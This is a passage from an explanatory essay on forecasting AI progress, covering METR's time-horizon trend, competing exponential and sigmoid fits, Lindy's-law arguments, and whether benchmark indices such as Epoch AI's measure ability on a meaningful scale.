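Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed another way to predict these jumps in 2024. They gave smaller models additional training on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a lower level of general skill. They measured how far the jump moved as they increased this training, and used that to estimate where it would occur in a model with no additional training. In the best cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much compute as the largest they had used. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' warning, which is enough to prepare for the next model but not to predict a date in the 2030s.

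In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict larger models' test performance from that of smaller ones, and found that performance scaled predictably on only 39% of tasks. Small changes in the setup, such as measuring the loss on a different collection of text, could make a predictable trend unpredictable.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models that reach the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they learned from the same mix of text. Each task therefore has its own curve linking loss to ability. Some of these curves are irregular, and on some, ability gets worse for a while as loss falls. A scaling law predicts how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but it doesn't predict how ability will change at a loss no model has yet reached.

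The curves change when developers change the training text or add reinforcement learning, and by 2026 developers were changing both from one model to the next. Forecasters could still predict the loss of a larger pretraining run fairly well. To predict which jobs the finished model could do, it made more sense to look at how AI performance on those jobs had changed over time.

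## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish, 2025 and 2026

The most influential record of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the time they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many people have since extended that trend to predict when AI will do a month's work unaided.

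### How METR measures a task

The study used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person thirty seconds or less, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between a minute and thirty hours, including a nine-minute task to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Computer programs score all the answers, so every task needs a result that a program can check.

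METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience on more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that suits quantities differing by multiples. For times of one hour and four hours, it gives two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

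Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length and p is the chance that the model completes it. The researchers fit h and β separately to each model's successes and failures. The formula gives 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 0.86, a roughly typical value in the study, a model has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task, 64% on a one-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures difficulty. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

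The researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On this line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter but double at almost the same rate.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks suit AI unusually well, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human timings, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

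The doubling time affects the forecast more than the starting horizon does, as it did with Drum's lake. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take eight more doublings, which is 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues use in this example. AI would reach that horizon 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon was half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time is twice as long.

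The researchers chose a month partly because new employees often start being useful after about that long. Their central estimate for AI with a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The faster growth since 2024 would bring that forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had only seven models from that period and put little weight on that faster trend.

### From two seconds to a working week

The faster growth continued. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR changed the collection again in November, so the horizons below are not strictly comparable.

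| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

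By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and too few hard tasks remained to measure the models properly. None of METR's tasks took longer than thirty hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could finish ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The result also depended heavily on how METR drew the curve. In March, METR (2026) tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only raise the model's measured success rate, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% only at longer task lengths. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, it warned that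 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November, using a new collection with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that cites The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

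That rate is tenfold a year, faster than even people who expected exponential growth had predicted. On the original trend, the horizon would have been about seven hours in November 2026. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, a working week.

### The lake argument with ability in place of hardware

Drum had to assume that AI will reach human level once computers have as much computing power as a brain, and that AI's ability rises with computing power. METR's trend doesn't depend on either assumption, because it is based on measurements of what AI can do.

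If the full lake represents a working month, a thousandth of it is ten minutes, and GPT-4o had a horizon of nine minutes in May 2024. The horizon has since reached a working week, about a quarter of a month, so the lake went from just under a thousandth full to a quarter full in two and a half years. At the latest rate, two more doublings would fill it by about the middle of 2027. The argument still depends on the doubling continuing and on human working time being a sensible scale for ability.

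Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had helped build AlphaGo, made this argument in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared AI doubters with the politicians and journalists of early 2020, who treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility long after anyone could have extrapolated the case numbers. He wrote that people saw AI make mistakes and concluded that it would never do the work properly, although a few years earlier it could not do the work at all. He also made three dated predictions.

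| Schrittwieser's prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models work on their own for a full eight-hour day | mid-2026 | Came true early at 50% success |
| At least one model matches human experts across many industries | end of 2026 | True on one test, false on another |
| Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | end of 2027 | Open |

METR's best estimate of the 50% time horizon passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, about four months early. But 50% success is a generous standard for a day's work, since few employers would accept that failure rate. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was only a little over an hour.

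Schrittwieser based the second prediction on GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When he wrote, the best model won or tied in 48% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2, so on this test the prediction came true a year early.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran a test closer to ordinary employment by giving six leading models real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The prediction seems to hold for assignments with complete instructions but not for jobs.

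### A sigmoid through the same points

The most detailed case against extending the trend is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Absolute growth on a sigmoid is fastest at the inflection point and slows afterwards. They found that this point came on 6 June 2025.

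A sigmoid of this kind starts to flatten at half its final height. Leading models had horizons of a little under two hours in mid-2025, so the curve levels off between three and four hours.

The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues matches the data closely, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms, so that being wrong by a given factor counts the same for short and long tasks. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. A sigmoid that fits the 2025 models this well gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly ten seconds instead of four minutes. That is wrong by a factor of more than twenty, but it barely raises the average error because the difference is under four minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair,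 and call their sigmoid a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

To explain a slowdown, they treat ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning that developers have trained into models since late 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. They estimate that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

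They also prove that when ability is the product of several sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced bends, its growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet flattened. With three technologies, the rate falls by a third of its initial value at each bend and reaches zero after the last. Growth stays exponential only if people keep inventing new technologies. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023, so on this account new technologies have more than made up for the old ones flattening.

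In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made the objection without any curve fitting. A baby doubles its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling at that rate. If it did, a baby born at seven and a half pounds would pass a trillion pounds at age twelve. Marcus called the mistake of assuming that such growth will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy", and saw it both in readings of METR's chart and in a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

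The comparison with a baby's growth works because everyone has seen adults. Someone who had seen only babies could not tell from the first four months when the growth would stop. The comparison also uses only one doubling, while METR's record contained more than fourteen by February 2026.

### Why early data cannot show the bend

Suppose the time horizon follows a sigmoid with an early doubling time of seven months. When an exponential with the same early growth would have reached a fraction x of the sigmoid's ceiling, the sigmoid has reached x/(1 + x) of it.

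| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Sigmoid, as a share of the ceiling | Sigmoid's doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 7.1 months |
| 10% | 9% | 7.7 months |
| 50% | 33% | 10.5 months |
| 100% | 50% | 14 months |
| 400% | 80% | 35 months |

The bend is in the fourth row. In the first row, almost four years earlier, the sigmoid and the exponential differ by 1%. Even at the bend, the sigmoid is still half the exponential, and METR's confidence interval for a single model often covers a factor of two in each direction. A researcher would need several models released after the bend to be confident that it had happened.

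The ceiling of a sigmoid fitted before then can land almost anywhere, because small errors in the last few points move it a long way. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting one. For the same reason, the good fit of METR's straight line shows only that the ceiling was well above the horizons measured so far.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the sceptics in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that forecasters tend to predict the flattening too early. In his first example, United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. In his second, energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to slow. In his third, "a team from Wharton" fitted a curve to METR's data in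 early 2026, and the next model's result was far above it.

That team is almost certainly Ge and colleagues. Two of the three work at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and their preprint came out on 9 February. They later presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The ICML abstract adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts but otherwise repeats the preprint's nearly word for word, so the forecast Alexander mocks is almost certainly the one in the ICML paper.

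Alexander doesn't name the model that overshot the sigmoid, but two models are good candidates. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint appeared, and that was already above the sigmoid's ceiling. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

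The forecast with two technologies stayed accurate a little longer. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. But METR's original trend gives only about four hours for July 2026, so both forecasts were too low by February. By November, five months after the supposed bend in reasoning, progress on METR's tasks still showed no sign of slowing. Ge and colleagues could answer that developers had made another breakthrough, which their theory allows. Forecasting with the theory then requires predicting breakthroughs, which they explicitly leave to others.

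Alexander chose examples in which people predicted a slowdown too early, so his examples don't show how often that happens. He also discusses the aircraft speed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, after rising through several generations of engine. The clock speeds of computer chips largely stopped rising after 2004, and the fast growth in training compute that OpenAI reported in 2018 had ended by 2020.

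### The 22% rule

Alexander proposes using Lindy's law when nobody understands the cause of a trend. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something will last about as long in the future as it already has. He dates AI's rapid improvement from 2019, seven years before he was writing, and puts the chance that the improvement ends within the next two years at 22%.

The calculation assumes that people observe the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already past is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100%. A trend that has lasted seven years will end within the next two only if those seven years are more than 7/9 of its life, and the chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In general, after t years, the chance of ending within the next s years is s/(t + s).

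This depends on the date from which time is measured. The table shows the formula's results for four trends that someone might have wanted to extend in May 2026.

| Trend | Began | Years so far | Chance of ending within two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of transistor counts | 1965 | 61 | 3% |
| Fast growth in training compute | 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| Growth in time horizons since GPT-2 | 2019 | 7 | 22% |
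| Faster growth since the first reasoning models | late 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

Alexander states his rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape. METR's doubling time got much shorter around 2024, so the last row applies under his wording, and a change within two years is slightly more likely than not. That change could be another acceleration or a return to doubling every seven months, and AI would keep improving in either case.

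The figure also depends on what "about as long again" means. With the formula above, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. If the average is seven years instead, the closest alternative distribution gives a chance of 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what his choice of distribution would mean in the case of AI.

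People also did not find this trend at random. METR drew attention to it after six years, when it was long enough to plot, and people rarely debate when a trend will end if it stops after a year. The 22% is too fragile to use as a probability, but it is a useful reminder that not knowing a trend's cause is no reason to expect it to end early.

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for two more years, it would grow from a working week to about two working years. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about two and a half months. AI would stay below METR's one-month threshold on these tasks only if growth slowed sharply almost at once.

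### What knowledge of the cause could add

Schrittwieser draws a comparison with Covid-19, but epidemiologists in early 2020 had information beyond the case numbers, and METR's chart lacks the equivalent for AI. They knew roughly how many people each patient infected and that almost nobody was immune, so they could tell that there would be people left to infect for a long time. They also knew what could slow the spread sooner, and it did slow when people stayed at home.

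Forecasters know some of the causes of AI progress, including the growth of computing power, and some of the physical and financial limits on that growth. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the faster growth since 2024 in the length of tasks AI can finish. Developers first gave it a small share of their compute, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, and task length should then grow more slowly unless better methods make up for it. Kwa and colleagues also warned that training models to carry out long series of actions might give a one-time boost. Knowing reinforcement learning's current share of compute would help forecasters more than another point on the chart, but companies rarely publish it.

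AI's contribution to its own development could instead make the horizon grow faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Kwa and colleagues write that an AI able to do everything an expert can, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

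Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Marcus also makes this point, which is a stronger objection than the baby example because it gives a reason why growth on METR's tasks might not carry over to other work. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

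Data from inside the AI companies also suggest this gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work with an extrapolation from METR's chart and Epoch AI's capability index. The extrapolation implies that the best models of September 2026 can finish tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' estimates are about twelve minutes and nine minutes.

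A factor of 133 is only about seven doublings, so if AI improves as fast at real research as on METR's tasks, it is about two years behind on research. The 2025 study supports that assumption, because models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But even the messiest tasks in that study were tidier than writing a good research paper, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolated between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish either a growth rate or a change in it.

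## Whether ability has a scale that can show exponential growth

On a linear axis, METR's time horizons rise ever more steeply, while Epoch AI's capability index, which covers many of the same models, rises in a nearly straight line. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that both charts show the same progress in different units, and that neither unit measures ability. If Lewis is right, "AI ability grows exponentially" has no clear meaning, and Drum's picture of ability filling up like a lake needs revising.

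### Order, equal steps and a true zero

Scales differ in how much their numbers allow one to say.

| Scale | What the numbers fix | Example | Claims that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | order only | places in a race | "better than" |
| Interval | order and the size of steps | degrees Celsius | "gained as much as last year", "speeding up" |
| Ratio | order, steps and a true zero | kelvins, FLOP/s | "twice as much", "doubles every year" |

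A claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale. Suppose a pond warms from 1 °C to 2, 4 and 8 °C on successive days. In Fahrenheit the readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, and in kelvins about 274, 275, 277 and 281. The warming speeds up on all three scales, because each day's rise is twice the last. But the reading doubles each day only in Celsius, whose zero is arbitrarily set at the freezing point of water. In kelvins, which are measured from absolute zero, the temperature rises by 2.6% over the whole period.

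Exam marks do not measure ability on a ratio scale. A pupil with six marks out of ten has 50% more marks than a pupil with four, but that does not make the first pupil 50% better at maths. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both get right, the marks become 16 and 14, and the lead shrinks to about 14% although neither pupil's ability has changed.

Lewis explains that interpreting such numbers takes two inferences, from the marks to whatever the test measures, and from there to what people care about. The order usually carries over even when these connections are loose, but equal differences in marks correspond to equal differences in what people care about only if the connections are almost perfect. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional,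 who is better than a child in a playground, but no scale gives the sizes of the two gaps.

### Test scores and chess ratings

AI researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob compares a benchmark score to a reflection in a funhouse mirror, distorted by the designers' choice of questions. For example, if a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, it has solved 60 more problems. It may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

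Even ranking two models by ability can be difficult. Vaintrob describes two Google models from late 2025, one of which solved more of FrontierMath's easier problems while the other solved more of its hardest ones. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

The value of an extra mark on a test also depends on the task. An autopilot is useless if it gives the right command only 99% of the time, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. But a system that made a major scientific discovery on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that designers often build benchmarks without the checks on validity and calibration that other sciences expect of measuring instruments.

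Chess ratings avoid some of these problems. A rating R is a logarithm, and it corresponds to a playing strength of

S = 10^(R/400)

Doubling a player's strength, S, doubles the odds of beating any given opponent, and a player with an S of zero would always lose. Playing strength therefore has a ratio scale. Chess programs' ratings have risen steadily by about 38 points a year, which amounts to 24% annual growth in strength, or a doubling about every three years. This progress is both linear in ratings and exponential in strength. The climb from beginner to champion looks gradual in ratings, but it is a 180,000-fold increase in strength, most of which comes near the end.

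On the strength scale, though, small fractions don't mean what Drum intended. A program with a thousandth of Kasparov's strength would be rated 1,200 points below him, at about 1,650, and would beat the average rated player more often than not.

Researchers can compute similar ratings for AI models by counting how often one model outscores another on a set of tests. Lewis objects that the odds of beating somebody are a good measure of ability only in a contest. A model that outscores another on 99.9% of coding tests has odds of about a thousand to one, but it isn't a thousand times as good a programmer. He also imagines a job applicant, Alice, who is 10% more productive than her rival, Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will often hire Bob. Alice's rating therefore depends on how small a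 difference the employer can detect, as well as on her productivity.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its numbers

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, measured by its number on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI gives the example of two real benchmarks with the same difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21,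 and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

Turning the formula round gives a model's number from its score s:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

An invented benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it has an ability of 140 + 10 × ln(0.73/0.27), or about 150. The table compares abilities calculated this way with those the same scores would give if scores rose with ability in a straight line, as steep as the middle of the S-curve.

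| Score | Index, from the S-curve | Index, from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 140 |
| 73% | 150 | 149 |
| 88% | 160 | 155 |
| 95% | 169 | 158 |

Four successive models with these scores would seem to improve at a nearly constant rate under the S-curve, but by less each time under the straight line. The scores are the same in both cases, so the spacing between models depends on the assumed shape. Real data hardly help to choose between the two. When Ho and colleagues fitted both shapes to the scores behind the original index, the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, explained 86.8%.

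Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale when some models have taken more than one of them. If the model at 160 scores only 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark's difficulty must be 170, and a later model that scores 50% on it also has a capability of 170. In practice, a program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian version of the method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

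Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by the same positive number and dividing the slopes by it. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, whereas GPT-5 had 2.65 in the first version of the scale. Neither version can show that one model is twice as capable as another.

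The index is therefore at best an interval scale. Epoch AI calls it linear and writes that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis compares this to saying that raising an IQ from 85 to 100 is the same improvement as raising it from 130 to 145, which is true only because the test makers defined it that way.

He doesn't think it matters much for the broad picture which common curve is used. Even replacing each model's number with its rank gives almost the same chart. He worries more that the method assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming. If the shape changed as benchmarks got harder, the same scores could fit ability that was accelerating or slowing down, so without the assumption the method can only rank the models.

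This affects a claim that many forecasters rely on, that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and treats the faster growth in METR's measure later that year as consistent with this. But from 2024 benchmark designers wrote many more tests of reasoning, which the newest models did best. Lewis finds that these later benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and suspects that the change in tests exaggerated the change in models. METR's collection similarly joins single-step tasks to longer ones, so the two measures might share a distortion instead of confirming each other.

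Lewis admits that his evidence fits a real acceleration just as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics, but not on the fourth, WeirdML. Developers had trained their models heavily on the kinds of task in the first three, which would explain the pattern even if the measures were sound.

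### Six models on two charts

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each model scores five points higher on an index than the last and has twice the time horizon. Five points per doubling is roughly the relation Epoch AI observed between its index and METR's time horizons in 2025. If C is a model's index score, its time horizon is 15 minutes × 2^((C − 100)/5).

| Month | Index | Time horizon | Share of the index's total rise | Share of the horizon's total rise |
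|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 105 | 30 minutes | 20% | 3% |
| 12 | 110 | 1 hour | 40% | 10% |
| 18 | 115 | 2 hours | 60% | 23% |
| 24 | 120 | 4 hours | 80% | 48% |
| 30 | 125 | 8 hours | 100% | 100% |

After a year, the company has come 40% of the way on the index but only 10% of the way on the horizon, because the index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, like the water in Drum's lake. Real models behave similarly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score C predicts METR's horizon fairly well as exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, which gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. At the rate C has been rising, the predicted horizon grows 7.6-fold a year.

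Neither chart is the true one, because both put the models in the same order and there is no third measurement of ability to show which spacing is right. People's impressions don't settle it either. METR's measured horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if hours measured ability in equal units, this update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that doubles regularly, and it is unobjectionable in the lake example, but it seems absurd as a description of ability.

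But on Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. The researchers suggest that this may be because data on old models is sparse.

Temperature measurement once had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid was in the thermometer. Physicists eventually found a scale that depends on neither liquid, using the fact that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the ratio of two absolute temperatures. Lewis hopes that a similar scale may be found for intelligence, but nobody has found one yet.

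### Why time horizons double

One explanation for the doubling of AI time horizons is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A child has to work out a multiplication that an adult remembers at once, and the same adult might need weeks of study to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an afternoon. Lewis writes the time a person needs as roughly 10^(difficulty − ability). If an AI mastered slightly harder tasks each month at a steady rate, its time horizon would then grow exponentially because of how human working time increases with difficulty.

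Psychologists' data on how long people take to answer test questions fit this reasonably well. METR's staff also finished some of its routine programming tasks about ten times as fast as outside contractors did, so whether something is a "two-hour task" depends on who is doing it.

The way large tasks break down into smaller ones could have the same effect. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If a task at each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, an AI that climbs one level a year triples its time horizon every year.

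The philosopher Toby Ord has developed a further explanation, based on the fact that one mistake can ruin a long task. If an AI has the same small chance p of failing at every step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/p steps, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If each minute of human work in the earlier table is one step, the six models get 95.5%, 97.7%, 98.9%, 99.4%, 99.7% and 99.86% of steps right. On a chart of reliability, the same company's progress would seem to level off.

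These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different futures. If error rates halve because developers keep multiplying the amount of relevant practice they give their models, the horizon should grow more slowly once they can't multiply it as fast. If the doubling comes only from how people's working time rises with difficulty, practice matters only through its effect on models' steady progress to harder tasks. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* notes that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so a longer horizon may partly reflect knowing more about machine learning.

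### Uneven skills

An index of AI ability assumes that ability is a single quantity. This is a fair approximation for comparing AI models with one another, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension in similar data and named it "Claudiness", for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

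The approximation gets much worse when the comparison includes people, as any forecast of human-level AI must. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and AI models on a common scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty can describe them. The post therefore rebuilds the index with four separate skills. The *ADELE technical blog* goes further by proposing a list of abilities defined in advance, because a model with only one to three underlying abilities could hardly have the jagged profile that people observe.

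How jagged a machine's abilities look depends on the observer. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who reports that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. No method of averaging uneven skills is neutral, either. If a machine has ten times the human level at one skill and a tenth of it at another, its arithmetic mean is 5.05 times the human level, while its geometric mean is exactly the human level.

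Moravec's landscape handles this better than Drum's lake because it has a separate peak for each skill, but it still has a single flood. AI learned to prove new theorems before it could reliably clean a house, so a closer comparison would be separate lakes that fill at different speeds and are full on different dates.

### Dates without units

Forecasters can answer much of this criticism, because the date when AI passes a threshold doesn't depend on the scale having equal units. In the invented series, a horizon of 64 hours is three doublings, or 15 index points, away. Both trends reach it 18 months after the last model. Relabelling the axis moves the curve and the threshold together, so any measure that reliably rises with ability is enough.

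The forecaster still has to choose a curve to extend, and a careless choice of axis can make the forecast wrong. For example, a straight line through the last two points on the chart of hours gains four hours every six months and takes seven years to reach 64. Past data can show which curve to prefer, without any theory of true ability. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons to make progress roughly linear, then fitted eight kinds of curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well each predicted the results of later ones.

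Lewis replies that a threshold only postpones the problem, because someone who extends a trend to a certain number of FLOP, or a certain time horizon, still has to show that reaching it will change anything. This is a serious weakness of the index, since Epoch AI itself says that the index's values mean nothing in isolation. Time horizons are better here because employers pay for work by the hour or the month, so a manager can picture what it would mean to hand over a month-long project. Vaintrob counts them among the more natural measures for a similar reason.

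Even so, doubling an AI's horizon need not double its usefulness. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers found that the effect of AI on productivity went only from a 20% loss to a possible 20% gain. Someone supervising an AI with a longer horizon steps in less often, but has more unfamiliar work to read each time before fixing it.

The criticism doesn't affect Drum's timetable, because the timetable is about computing power, which has equal units and a true zero. Whether matching the brain's computing power would bring human ability is a separate question, which can also be framed in terms of dates.

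Suddenness also doesn't depend on the scale if it means a short time between two events, such as the first AI that can do an hour of a programmer's work and the first that can do a month of it. The time between them is the same however ability is measured. By this test, progress in chess was slow, because computers took decades to cross the range of human ability, whether measured in rating points or odds of winning.

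Claims about how much ability had grown by some date are unfounded. A machine with a thousandth of a brain's computing power need not have a thousandth of a person's ability, and nothing shows that most of the growth in ability comes in the last few doublings. An AI with a time horizon of a working week is about a quarter of the way to a horizon of a working month, but it need not have a quarter of the ability that month-long projects require. Sceptics can't draw such conclusions either. Small gains on an index don't show that AI is improving slowly, and a model that solves half of FrontierMath isn't necessarily halfway to doing a mathematician's job.

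## Mathematics and the economy up to 2026

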